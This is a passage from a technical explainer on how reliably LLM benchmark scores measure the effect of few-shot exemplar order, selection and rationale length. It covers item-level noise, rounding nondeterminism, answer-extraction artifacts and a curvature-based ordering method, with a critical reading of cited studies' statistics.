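$V_{\text{prompt}}$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, so it counts flips that cancel out as well as flips that favour one prompt. For example, a model with 63% accuracy might have an order sensitivity of 1.39 points on 500 questions that is pure item-level noise. The total variance of its answers is $0.63 \times 0.37 \approx 0.233$, and $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is 0.097, or 41% of that. A paper could therefore report that 41% of the variance comes from the prompt even though no order is better than any other. Romanou and colleagues also ran each prompt only once, and they note that $V_{\text{prompt}}$ therefore includes any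 variation between identical runs.

Some of the alterations did harm performance, which shows in the average scores but not in the variance share. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful change to words or letters lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points, and the most harmful paraphrase lowered it by 0.4.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, separates the two kinds of effect. In a test with $N$ questions and $V$ prompts, the prompts contribute

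$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question} \times \text{prompt}}}{NV}$$

to the variance of the average score. The first term is the general advantage of some prompts over others, and it does not shrink as the number of questions grows. The second comes from prompts that suit particular questions, and it does shrink. Messing tried four wordings of the prompt on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the accuracies ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. All the prompt terms together made up 2.7% of the variance of the average score, and about 80% came from the choice of questions.

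Adding questions is one way to tell item-level noise from a general effect. If the 1.39-point standard deviation were all item-level noise, it would fall to about 0.86 when the same orders were tested on all 1,319 GSM8K questions, while a general effect would stay the same size.

### Testing for more than noise

Cochran's Q test uses the saved answers to check more directly whether order affects accuracy. It uses $d$, the share of questions that the model answers correctly under one order but not the other, averaged over all pairs of orders. If only chance were at work, the standard deviation of accuracy across orders would be about $\sqrt{d/2n}$, where $n$ is the number of questions. With ten orders, the observed standard deviation has to be at least about 1.37 times this value to be significant at the usual 5% level.

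Suppose again that ten orders have a standard deviation of 1.39 points on 500 questions. If they disagree on 19% of the questions, noise alone can account for all of that spread. If they disagree on only 10%, noise alone would produce a standard deviation of 1.0 point, and the observed 1.39 is just large enough to suggest that some orders are better.

The standard deviation of a prompt's scores over a few reruns is a simpler measure of noise, but a poor one, because it is estimated from only a handful of averages. Wang illustrates this with five runs on 100 questions, where the model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. The variance estimated from the five averages has itself a variance about 500 times as large as that of the estimate from the individual answers.

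If only chance separates two orders, their numbers of correct answers should differ by no more than about twice the square root of the number of disagreements. With 97 disagreements, chance could explain a gap of up to 19 questions, or 3.8 points. This test only works if the experimenter picks the two orders before seeing the scores, because the best and worst of ten will differ by about that much by chance.

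Another test is whether the orders that score best on some questions also score best on others. For this, one can split the questions randomly into halves, rank the orders by accuracy on each half, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. If the orders differ only because of item-level noise, the correlation should be zero on average. A real effect can still give a low correlation, because accuracy is noisier on half the questions. If half of the variance in accuracy between orders on the full 500 questions is real, the expected correlation between halves of 250 is only about 0.33.

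With ten orders, chance alone often produces a correlation of that size, so one exemplar set isn't enough to tell whether the correlation is real. Averaging the correlations over ten sets reduces the chance error to about 0.1, which is another reason to use a grid.

Li and colleagues did something similar when they chose the best order on separate development questions and then scored it on the test questions. On GSM8K, the chosen order beat the average order for all 11 models they tried, though for seven of them the gain was at most slightly more than a point. This suggests that order has some real effect on GSM8K, which the size of the spread alone could not show.

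### The error from having a limited number of questions

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its makers could have written, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. For accuracy $a$ on $n$ questions, the ordinary sampling error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

A model with 63% accuracy on the 1,319 questions of GSM8K has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 60.4% to 65.6%. For a model with 50% accuracy on a 200-question validation set, the standard error is 3.5 points and the interval is 43% to 57%. At the same accuracy on the 30 AIME questions from a single year, the standard error would be 9 points.

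Whether this error matters depends on the claim. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is an estimate for a broader population of similar questions. Sampling error applies to generalized accuracy, so someone who reports that a prompt solves 63% of school mathematics problems needs to include it.

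When every order is tested on the same questions, much of the sampling error cancels out, because an unusually hard sample lowers all the scores. Wang splits the total variance $a(1-a)$ into two parts, one from differences in difficulty between questions and the other from varying answers to the same question. Only the second part contributes to the spread between orders on a fixed test, so item-level noise is never larger than the ordinary sampling error. If each order had its own 500 questions, differences in difficulty would add to the spread and could hide a real effect. For the same reason, it is better to compare two prompting methods in pairs, on the same questions.

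### The same prompt can give different answers

Identical prompts often give different outputs even with greedy decoding (temperature zero). Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times each at temperature zero with the same prompts and a fixed seed. On some of the eight tasks, the best and worst runs differed by 5 to 15 points. With few-shot prompts, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on only half of the 100 college mathematics questions. The prompts did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, and the models are now old.

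The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the order in which it adds numbers changes mainly with the size of the batch, so a user's output depends on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the unpredictable order in which parallel cores finish, a common explanation, is not the main problem, since repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave exactly the same result each time.

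The company's test, described in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, produced 80 different completions from 1,000 identical requests. After the engineers made the arithmetic independent of batch size, all 1,000 completions were the same. This change makes inference slower, by an average of about 34% in the version described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

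Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how rounding affects accuracy. They ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups that differed only in batch size and in the type and number of graphics processors. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, accuracy on 500 MATH problems had a standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.6 points across set-ups. With the more precise 32-bit format FP32, the standard deviation was at most about 0.2 points. In one case, a model gave the next word "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up, but 46.64% and 46.65% on another, so greedy decoding chose a different word and the solutions diverged.

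The range of 0.8 to 1.6 points is about as large as the 1.39 points for reordering on GSM8K, also with 500 questions. The models and benchmarks differ, and a study that uses one machine and batch size will have less of this noise. Still, a grid with one run per prompt cannot separate the effect of order from the effect of rounding, or of sampling if the temperature is above zero. Li and colleagues do not report their temperature.

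Repeating the runs solves this. If the standard deviation is 1.0 point across identical runs and 1.39 points across runs with different orders, then order accounts for $\sqrt{1.39^2 - 1.0^2} \approx 1.0$ point. On a hosted service, mixing the requests for different orders also helps, because a change in traffic then affects them all alike.

Two published scores for code-davinci-002 with the same eight exemplars differ by three points. Rounding is probably not the cause, because hardware noise of the size that Yuan and colleagues found in ordinary instruction-tuned models would rarely produce such a gap on 1,319 questions. A difference in scoring or in the model behind the service seems more likely.

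Reasoning models are affected more because they write long outputs, in which an early difference can grow. One distilled DeepSeek model had a standard deviation of 9 points on AIME 2024, although that is fewer than three questions. *MARO* (2026) cites earlier work in which reported improvements on small benchmarks fell within the variation between runs.

Temperature zero isn't always available. According to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature, although three runs of the same few-shot prompt all had success rates close to 96%. *M-GATE* (2026) points out that temperature zero still removes most of the variation where it is available. The remaining variation affects questions where the model finds two options almost equally likely, whereas sampling can change any answer that the model isn't certain of. Yuan and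 colleagues recommend either using FP32 for a single greedy run, or sampling several runs and reporting the average and its error.

### Scoring errors that look like reasoning errors

The program that extracts the answers can make results appear sensitive to the exemplars. If one version of the exemplars leads the model to end with "The answer is 15" and another with "So 15 rolls are left", a program that searches for "The answer is" will score the second version lower even when the reasoning is the same.

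Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, asked how much reported prompt sensitivity comes from scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 differently worded templates. They scored the results with conventional methods and also with another language model as judge, which compared each response with the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the conventional method compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer options. With this method, Gemma 2's scores ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

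The effect also appeared in an older model, Llama 2 7B, whose standard deviation was 14 points with conventional scoring and 1.8 with the judge.

Both methods showed little sensitivity on MATH. The conventional program for MATH simplified each expression and checked whether it was mathematically equal to the correct answer. The 12 MATH templates also used different worked examples, so this result is evidence about few-shot prompts as well as wording.

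Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity is an artifact. This is well supported for average accuracy in their tests, but the prompt may still affect individual answers. When people checked GPT-4.1-mini's answers to 50 MATH questions, they found that the model got 32% of the questions right under some templates and wrong under others. This implies that two templates disagreed on between 5% and 17% of the questions. The average stayed stable because the flips largely cancelled out, as expected from item-level noise.

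How often extraction fails depends on the model and the task. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, told 36 models to end with "Final answer:" and the answer, which they then extracted by pattern matching. On mathematics, extraction failed for over 60% of Llama 3 70B's outputs. Across the three model families they report in detail, scoring by pattern matching lowered measured accuracy in mathematics by 5 to 30 points. Llama 3 70B lost the most and fell 13 places in the ranking, behind models that merely followed the format better. Pattern matching was more reliable on GSM8K, where it agreed with the reference judgement on 94.4% of answers, than on MATH, where it agreed on 73.3%.

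A more flexible answer-extraction program can read more outputs, but it can also pick out the wrong answer. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) tries four rules in turn on GSM8K: a number after a marker, a boxed number, the words "the answer is", and finally the last number in the text. This leaves under 0.1% of outputs unreadable, but the last-number rule misread correct answers in Cheng and colleagues' tests. A rule that is too strict can miss the answer entirely. A multilingual extractor examined in *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) returned nothing unless a fixed phrase was present, and it did not allow for the decimal commas used in French and German.

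Only a person reading the outputs can measure both errors. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports a manual check of 500 responses. The program had extracted an answer from 98.7% of them, with a false positive rate of 0.9%. When a test compares prompts, the sample should include every variant, because error rates of 1% on one and 4% on another would look like a three-point effect of the prompt.

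Recording why an answer was wrong also helps. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) separates wrong answers from outputs with no readable answer and from requests that crashed or timed out. *GEMS* (2026) adds a category for outputs that hit the length limit in mid-sentence. These distinctions can change the diagnosis. *Well, Keep Thinking* (2025) found that in 58% of Llama 3.1 8B's incorrect responses on GSM8K, the model had stopped without attempting an answer. Exemplars that lower this percentage make the model attempt more answers but don't improve its arithmetic.

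Researchers also differ in how they count unreadable outputs. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* counts them as wrong, while *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* leaves them out. If a prompt produces 80 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 10 unreadable outputs, its accuracy is 80% by the first rule and 89% by the second. Leaving them out raises the measured accuracy of a prompt that makes the model fail to finish on hard questions, so researchers comparing prompts should count them as wrong and report their number separately.

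## Choosing the order of the examples

Eight examples can be arranged in 40,320 orders, so most prompt writers pick one and never test the others. The best-known evidence that this is risky comes from classification tasks, where the model answers with a single label and writes no reasoning. Order usually matters less in chain-of-thought prompts for mathematics, but it can matter a lot when a reasoning task has only two possible answers.

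### Large effects in classification

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tested a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on SST-2, a benchmark for classifying phrases from film reviews as positive or negative. They drew ten sets of four labelled examples and tried all 24 orders of each. Reordering could move accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4%. Using more examples, up to 16, did not reliably narrow the spread.

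They traced much of the spread to two biases. Majority-label bias is a tendency to predict the most common label among the examples, and recency bias is a tendency to predict the label that appears near the end. Recency bias can outweigh majority-label bias. When three positive examples were followed by one negative example, the model labeled nearly 90% of the reviews negative.

These biases shift the model's probabilities, but the probabilities can still be used to separate good reviews from bad ones. One prompt biased the model so strongly towards "Positive" that it mislabelled many negative reviews. Raising the cutoff for "Positive" from a probability of 50% to 68% would have given 94% accuracy.

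Zhao and colleagues therefore measured the model's bias toward certain labels and corrected for it. They replaced the review with a meaningless input such as "N/A", for which an unbiased model would give each label 50%. In one case the model gave "Positive" 61.8%. They then divided each label's probability for a real review by its probability for the meaningless input. A review that the model rates 60% positive gets 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for "Positive" and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for "Negative", so its corrected label is "Negative".

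Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, also found that most bad orders led the model to predict some labels too often. When they applied this correction, accuracy rose but still varied a lot with the order, so a constant bias towards one label doesn't fully explain why order matters.

Lu and colleagues found no order that suited every model. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 but 51.6% with a 0.8-billion-parameter one. When they ranked all 24 orders by accuracy, the rankings for the 2.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 correlated at only 0.05. Greater size helped on some tasks. The largest GPT-3 averaged 93.9% on SST-2, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but 71.2% on Subj, which separates subjective sentences from objective ones, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. To save money,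 they tested that model on only two sets of examples, in 12 orders each.

Their remedy picks an order without labelled data. The model generates some inputs and labels them under each candidate order. The method then keeps the order that gives the most even mix of labels. Across 11 classification tasks, this raised the accuracy of GPT models by a relative 13%. The method has no obvious counterpart in mathematics, where there is no fixed set of labels to balance.

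Order matters partly because most language models process text from left to right. A model's internal representation of an example can include information from earlier examples but not later ones, so it depends on the example's position. *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024) found that these models are more sensitive to order than prefix models, which can process the examples in both directions.

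*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) found that a model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text, is biased towards late examples, but that other components cancel most of this recency bias. With 24 of those components disabled, the model was biased towards whichever label came last. In the intact model, reordering 12 examples left the average margin between labels unchanged. However, it changed the odds by a factor of more than 2.7 on half of the prompts, which resembles noise at the level of individual prompts.

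### Why written reasoning should reduce the effect

The answer to a school mathematics question can be almost any number, so the exemplars rarely have a majority label. The model also writes its reasoning before its answer, and once it has written "24 − 9 =", the next number should depend much more on this subtraction than on the last exemplar's answer.

The bias persists even when there are many possible answers. Zhao and colleagues also had GPT-3 complete facts such as "Obama was born in". With four examples in the prompt, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four example answers, although only 24.7% should have. It overused the answers from the last two examples more than those from the first two. But GPT-3 had to answer without reasoning first, so these results are weak evidence about prompts with rationales.

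Label order is still a problem in reasoning tasks with yes-or-no answers. In StrategyQA or the coin-flip task, several exemplars in a row can have the same answer, as they can in SST-2.

### Early tests on chain-of-thought prompts

Wei and colleagues tested LaMDA 137B with their examples in five random orders. They repeated the test with rationales that two other writers, B and C, wrote for the same questions. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the five orders, in percentage points.

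| Task | Original rationales | Writer B | Writer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| SVAMP | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| MAWPS | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Last-letter concatenation | 3.8 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Coin flip | 0.3 | 7.9 | 11.1 |

The arithmetic results support the idea that order matters less when answers are numbers. Accuracy varies most on the coin flip task. Wei and colleagues suggest this is because several exemplars in a row have the same answer, which Zhao and colleagues had found to be the cause in classification. A standard deviation of 11.1 points is too large to be noise from individual questions on any test with more than about 20 questions.

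With the original rationales, however, the order made almost no difference on coin flip, where LaMDA's score of 99.6% left little room for variation. A task's sensitivity to order can therefore depend greatly on who wrote the rationales.

Five orders give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a measured standard deviation of 0.4 points is compatible with a true value from about 0.24 to 1.15. LaMDA also got 86% of the GSM8K questions wrong, and it would probably have missed most of these in any order. Scores could vary more for a model that can solve more of the questions.

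Shum and colleagues then shuffled the original eight exemplars ten times and tested them on GSM8K with a newer OpenAI model. The lowest score was 59.8%, which they describe as 3.3 points below the average of 63.1% that Wei and colleagues reported. However, 63.1% is code-davinci-002's score with a single order, not an average. To save computing time, Wei and colleagues averaged over orders only for LaMDA and for one robot-planning task on PaLM.

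The comparison is therefore between the worst of ten orders in one team's tests and one order in another's. The original self-consistency experiments, using greedy decoding with the same model and exemplars, scored 60.1%, only 0.3 points above the worst of the ten. The average and standard deviation of the ten shuffles would be more informative, but Shum and colleagues report only the lowest score in their discussion.

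### Fifteen models on the same grid

Li and colleagues compared order with selection in a much larger test. On GSM8K, the average sensitivity was 1.39 points for order and 2.20 for selection, a selection-to-order ratio of 1.58. The ratio was 1.33 on MATH and averaged 1.09 on the classification tasks. The choice of exemplars therefore mattered more than their order in mathematics, while the two mattered about equally in classification.

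The averages conceal large differences between models. All figures below are standard deviations in points, with order sensitivity first and selection sensitivity second.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | Average of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.2 / 2.5 | 1.6 / 2.2 | 1.2 / 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1 / 1.5 | 1.0 / 1.4 | 2.8 / 3.9 |
| Distilled DeepSeek 7B | 1.5 / 2.3 | 4.4 / 4.8 | 2.9 / 2.8 |
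| Gemma 3 27B | 2.0 / 4.4 | 0.6 / 0.8 | 1.6 / 2.6 |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.0 / 0.9 | 2.2 / 1.6 | 2.3 / 2.0 |

GPT-5-nano, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-5, has the lowest ratio of selection to order sensitivity (0.85), and Li and colleagues describe it as apparently the most sensitive to order. However, three other models have higher order sensitivity. Two classification tasks, one on news articles (3.8 points) and one on encyclopedia entries (6.1 points), account for much of GPT-5-nano's average order sensitivity. On GSM8K, it was the least sensitive to order of all 15 models.

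The distilled DeepSeek model's 4.4-point difference on MATH is much larger than item-level noise could produce, so order had a real effect. But the model averaged only 12.4% on MATH in a related test by Li and colleagues, although DeepSeek reports that it solves 55.5% of the much harder AIME 2024 questions. Many of its outputs must have been incomplete or in a format that the scoring program could not read. The order may have changed how often this happened and had little effect on how well the model did the mathematics.

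### Searching for a good order

Li and colleagues also tried up to 128 random orders, scored them on 1,000 development questions, and tested the highest-scoring one on 500 other questions. On GSM8K, the selected order beat the average order by a median of 0.9 points across 11 models. The two distilled DeepSeek models gained the most, 4.1 and 4.4 points.

Li and colleagues say that on generation tasks such as GSM8K the search recovers over 95% of the accuracy of the best order, but an average order often does nearly as well without any search. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, the best order scored 69.6% on the test questions, the chosen order 66.9%, and the average order 65.8%, which is 94.5% of the best accuracy.

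The paper's text describes a search for the single reshuffling of the alphabetical list that does best on average over ten exemplar sets, but its pseudocode picks a separate best order for each set, as a prompt writer would. The search described in the text would test whether, for example, moving the alphabetically fifth exemplar to the front helps regardless of which exemplars are in the set, and there is little reason why it should.

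Averaged over the 11 models, the best of the 128 orders beat the average order by 3.7 points on the GSM8K test questions. If each score comes from one exemplar set, item-level noise could account for nearly all of this gap, since the best of 128 random scores with a standard deviation of 1.4 points lies about 3.6 points above their average. If each score is an average over ten sets, the noise is only about a third as large, and the gap suggests a real effect.

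If the pseudocode is right, the gain on new questions gives a rough idea of how much order really matters. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the real differences between orders, in points, and suppose that real differences and noise together give 1.4 points on 500 questions. The expected gain from picking the best of $P$ orders on $n$ development questions is then about

$$\text{gain} \approx \frac{c_P\,\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + (1.4^2 - \sigma^2)\,\frac{500}{n}}}$$

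Here $c_P$ is the expected highest value among $P$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 2.6 for 128 draws and 1.5 for ten. With 128 orders and 1,000 questions, a gain of 0.9 points implies that $\sigma$ is about 0.6. A good order therefore adds around a point to a typical model's GSM8K score in this test.

A good order for one dataset did not help on another. When Li and colleagues applied the best GSM8K order to MATH, accuracy averaged 14.5% over nine models, against 14.8% for an average order and 18.8% for the best MATH order. The best MATH order scored 40.0% on GSM8K, the same as an average order. But the two datasets use different exemplars, so the researchers seem to have transferred only a pattern of positions in an alphabetical list. Lu and colleagues' finding that good orders do not transfer between models is stronger evidence, because their exemplars stayed the same.

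### When the prompt has dozens of exemplars

Earlier studies of classification found that order matters less as the number of examples grows. Chung and colleagues report the opposite for reasoning tasks, where the standard deviation across five random orders increased with the number of examples. They then repeated the test on a new sample of examples. The table gives the standard deviations from that repeat, in points, for prompts that used the datasets' own rationales.

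| Model and task | 16 | 32 | 64 | Largest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.76 (128) |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 1.42 (128) |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 1.58 (90) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, geometry | 3.58 | 8.08 | 6.42 | 6.29 (90) |

Only Qwen2.5-14B shows a steady rise, and even its near doubling could be chance because each figure comes from just five orders. Qwen3-14B shows no increase. The repeat does support the weaker claim that adding reasoning exemplars does not reliably make order matter less.

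Llama's spread is too large to be explained by item-level noise, which could account for at most about 2.1 points at its accuracy. The spread also depended on who wrote the rationales. The standard deviation fell to between 0.7 and 1.6 points when Llama had generated the rationales itself, even though the researchers kept only those that ended in wrong answers. Qwen3-8B's spread likewise stopped growing when it had its own rationales, falling from 0.79 points with 16 exemplars to 0.49 with 128.

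### Ordering exemplars to avoid abrupt changes

Chung and colleagues propose that models do better when each exemplar follows smoothly from the one before, as in a textbook. To measure smoothness, they use an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. Each exemplar, with its question, rationale and answer, becomes a point $\mathbf{e}_i$ in a space with many dimensions, and an order becomes a path through the points. Write $\mathbf{s}_i$ for the step from exemplar $i-1$ to exemplar $i$, which is the difference between their two points. The curvature at exemplar $i$ is the angle $\theta_i$ by which the path turns there, between the step that arrives and the step that leaves:

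$$\cos\theta_i = \frac{\mathbf{s}_i \cdot \mathbf{s}_{i+1}}{|\mathbf{s}_i|\,|\mathbf{s}_{i+1}|}$$

Suppose three exemplars lie on a straight line at 0, 1 and 2. In the order 0, 1, 2, the path continues in the same direction, so the angle is 0°, but in the order 0, 2, 1, it doubles back, so the angle is 180°.

Across random orders of 128 exemplars on three mathematics tasks, curvature had a correlation of −0.547 with accuracy, so smoother orders tended to give higher accuracy. This is weak evidence if each correlation was calculated from the five orders per task that Chung and colleagues used to measure the spread. With five points, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.88 to be significant at the 5% level.

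They also suggest that curvature explains why the spread grows, since a longer random order is likely to contain more abrupt jumps. But their smoothness score uses the average angle, which varies less between random orders as prompts grow longer, because a 128-exemplar prompt has 126 angles to average and a 16-exemplar prompt has only 14.

Their ordering method, Curvilinear Demonstration Selection (CDS), works as follows:

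1. Embed every exemplar as a point.
2. For each ordered pair $i, j$, calculate the distance between the two points and divide it by the largest distance between any two exemplars. This gives $\delta_{ij}$.
3. Find the exemplar $k$ closest to the midpoint between $i$ and $j$. Calculate the angle between the step from $i$ to $j$ and the step from $j$ to $k$, and divide it by 180°. This gives $\gamma_{ij}$.
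4. Add the two to get the cost of placing $j$ straight after $i$: $D_{ij} = \delta_{ij} + \gamma_{ij}$.
5. Look for a cheap round trip through all the exemplars, a version of the travelling salesman problem. Start by always moving to the cheapest unvisited exemplar, then reverse stretches of the route wherever that lowers the cost.
6. Cut the round trip at its longest link to get an order. Repeat from up to ten starting points and keep the order with the smallest average curvature.

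The procedure takes less than a minute on an ordinary processor for 128 exemplars. Step 3 does not measure the turns in the final order, because $k$ need not come after $j$. If $k$ lies halfway between $i$ and $j$, going from $j$ to $k$ means turning back, and $\gamma_{ij}$ reaches its maximum of 1. This high value discourages going directly from $i$ to $j$ and skipping the exemplar between them.

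Chung and colleagues compared CDS with the exemplars' original order. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, for each number of exemplars.

| Model | Task | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2 | Geometry | +5.2 | +3.3 | +5.4 | +0.2 |
| gpt-5.2 | Number theory | −0.4 | +1.5 | +3.5 | +0.4 |
| gpt-5.2 | DetectiveQA | 0.0 | +0.6 | +1.3 | +2.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | Geometry | −0.6 | +2.5 | +3.8 | +0.8 |
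| Qwen3-14B | Number theory | −1.1 | −0.1 | +1.5 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | DetectiveQA | +0.6 | +1.3 | +2.6 | +2.6 |

CDS did better in 18 of the 24 comparisons and worse in five. The average gain was 1.6 points, well below the 3.81% that Chung and colleagues report in their introduction.

The tests are small, which limits what any single gain can show. The scores are consistent with 479 questions in geometry, 540 in number theory and 154 in DetectiveQA, so the largest gain is 26 questions, and a gain of 2.6 points on DetectiveQA is four questions. If two orders give different results on 10% of the questions, chance could explain a gap of up to about 14 questions in geometry and eight in DetectiveQA. By this standard, gpt-5.2's geometry gains with 16 and 64 exemplars are probably real, but no single DetectiveQA result is convincing. Nearly all the DetectiveQA gains are in the same direction,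 which is some evidence of a real effect, but the comparisons aren't independent because they all use the same 154 questions.

Switching to another embedding model, bge-m3, changed the gains. With 64 geometry examples, gpt-5.2's gain fell from 5.4 points to 1.5, while Qwen3-14B's rose from 3.8 to 5.2.

The original order is also a weak baseline, because it is a single order that may have happened to score poorly. The average over random orders is a better baseline, and Chung and colleagues report it for Qwen3-14B in number theory, though with a different sample of exemplars. CDS scored 0.2 to 1.1 points below the random-order average at each of the four prompt sizes.

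To test curvature more directly, Chung and colleagues built a jumpy order from the same exemplars. They kept the distance term but reversed the angle term, replacing $\gamma_{ij}$ with the largest $\gamma$ minus $\gamma_{ij}$. Related exemplars still tended to stay close together, but the path turned sharply. With bge-m3 embeddings, CDS beat the jumpy order in all 16 comparisons on geometry and number theory, by 0.2 to 7.7 points (2.7 on average).

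Such consistency is hard to attribute to chance. But most of the gap came from the jumpy order, which scored 1.7 points below the original order on average, while CDS scored 1.0 point above it. In number theory, CDS was no better than the original order, and the jumpy order was 3.0 points worse. A deliberately abrupt order can evidently lower scores, but the evidence that a smooth order beats an ordinary shuffle is much weaker.

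A simpler rule is to go from easy to hard. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Learn Step by Step*, ranked examples by difficulty, using human judgement or a measure computed by a model, and reported that this order helped open-source models. *Problem-Solving Logic Guided Curriculum In-Context Learning for LLMs Complex Reasoning* (2025) sorted examples by the number of operations in their solutions. Its baselines included the usual hand-written examples, so those comparisons changed the examples as well as their order. Both rules take little enough effort to include among the candidates in a search.

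### A procedure for choosing an order

1. Choose the exemplars before the order. A good order cannot always rescue a bad set. In *Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning* (2022), which tested GPT-2 on sorting questions by type, even the best of 24 orders left 9 of 30 sets below the accuracy of random examples.
2. If the task has only a few possible answers, mix them through the prompt and avoid ending with several of the same kind. Then check whether the model gives one answer much too often.
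3. Draw ten random orders, adding an easy-to-hard or CDS order if desired. Score all of them on the same 500 validation questions, or on 250 if runs are expensive. Li and colleagues found little benefit from using more than about 250.
4. Compare the spread with the noise. If it is no larger, keep any of the orders and stop searching.
5. If it is larger, test the best two or three on new validation questions and keep the winner.
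6. Repeat the search after changing the model, the exemplars or the task.

By the formula above, testing ten orders on 500 questions takes 5,000 runs and should gain about 0.4 points for a typical model on GSM8K. Testing 128 orders on 1,000 questions should gain about 0.9 points but takes 128,000 runs, which will seldom be worthwhile. A short search is worthwhile when order has a large effect. If the real differences between orders have a standard deviation of 5 points, as they might on a task like coin flip, testing ten orders on only 250 questions should gain more than 6 points.

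Reducing the variation in accuracy across example orders does not necessarily improve accuracy. In *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, Schoch and Ji (2025) selected examples that performed well across different orders. The resulting prompts were stable but less accurate than prompts with randomly chosen examples.

For measuring a model or comparing prompting methods, averaging accuracy over several random orders is better than searching for the best order. With a standard deviation of 1.4 points across orders, a ten-order average is typically off by about 0.4 points because of the choice of orders, while a single order could easily be 2 points too high or too low.

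An application can run each question with several example orders and take a majority vote on the answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language Models*, with 40 outputs per question on PaLM 540B and GPT-3. Voting over shuffled prompts worked better on almost every task when the model sampled its outputs than when it used greedy decoding. Self-consistency, which here meant sampling 40 outputs from one fixed order and voting, did about as well as shuffling and sampling together. Shuffling therefore adds little accuracy for someone who already uses self-consistency, though it avoids relying on a single order that might be bad.

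## Choosing how much reasoning to write for each question

The baker's two calculations can be explained in two sentences or six. Longer rationales make the prompt more expensive and usually make the model's own solutions longer. Their effect on accuracy depends on the model and the task, and the best-known evidence that they improve it is weaker than it looks.

### Concise rationales on an early model

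The person who wrote the original rationales also wrote a deliberately concise set for the same questions. Wei and colleagues give the example of a question that starts with nine computers and adds five more on each of four days. The original rationale takes several short sentences to reach 29, while the concise one goes straight to the same two calculations, 5 × 4 = 20 and 9 + 20 = 29.

The table gives LaMDA 137B's accuracy in percent, averaged over five orders of the exemplars. ASDiv is another collection of school word problems. In the "equation only" version, the rationale was a single equation with no words.

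| Benchmark | No rationale | Equation only | Concise | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 6.5 | 5.4 | 11.1 | 14.3 |
| SVAMP | 29.5 | 35.1 | 38.7 | 36.7 |
| ASDiv | 40.1 | 45.9 | 48.0 | 46.6 |
| MAWPS | 43.2 | 50.1 | 59.6 | 57.9 |

Shorter rationales scored 3.2 points lower than the originals on GSM8K, a difference of about 42 questions, and 1.4 to 2.0 points higher on the easier benchmarks. The GSM8K drop is far larger than the variation from reordering the examples, which had a standard deviation of 0.4 points or less. The MAWPS gain is less certain because scores with the original rationales varied by 1.5 points there. Changing the writer had at least as large an effect on GSM8K as shortening the rationales. Writer C's rationales for the same eight questions scored 17.6%, 3.3 points above the originals.

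Removing the words altogether did more harm. Wei and colleagues give the example of a ping-pong player who scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the second 20. With equation-only exemplars, LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6. This equation multiplies minutes by a percentage, and the arithmetic is also wrong. The left side equals 9, which happens to be the correct answer to the question. With full rationales, the model calculated that the player scored 5 points in the second half, then added the first 4. On GSM8K, the words helped LaMDA keep track of what each number meant.

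### Adding steps to the same questions

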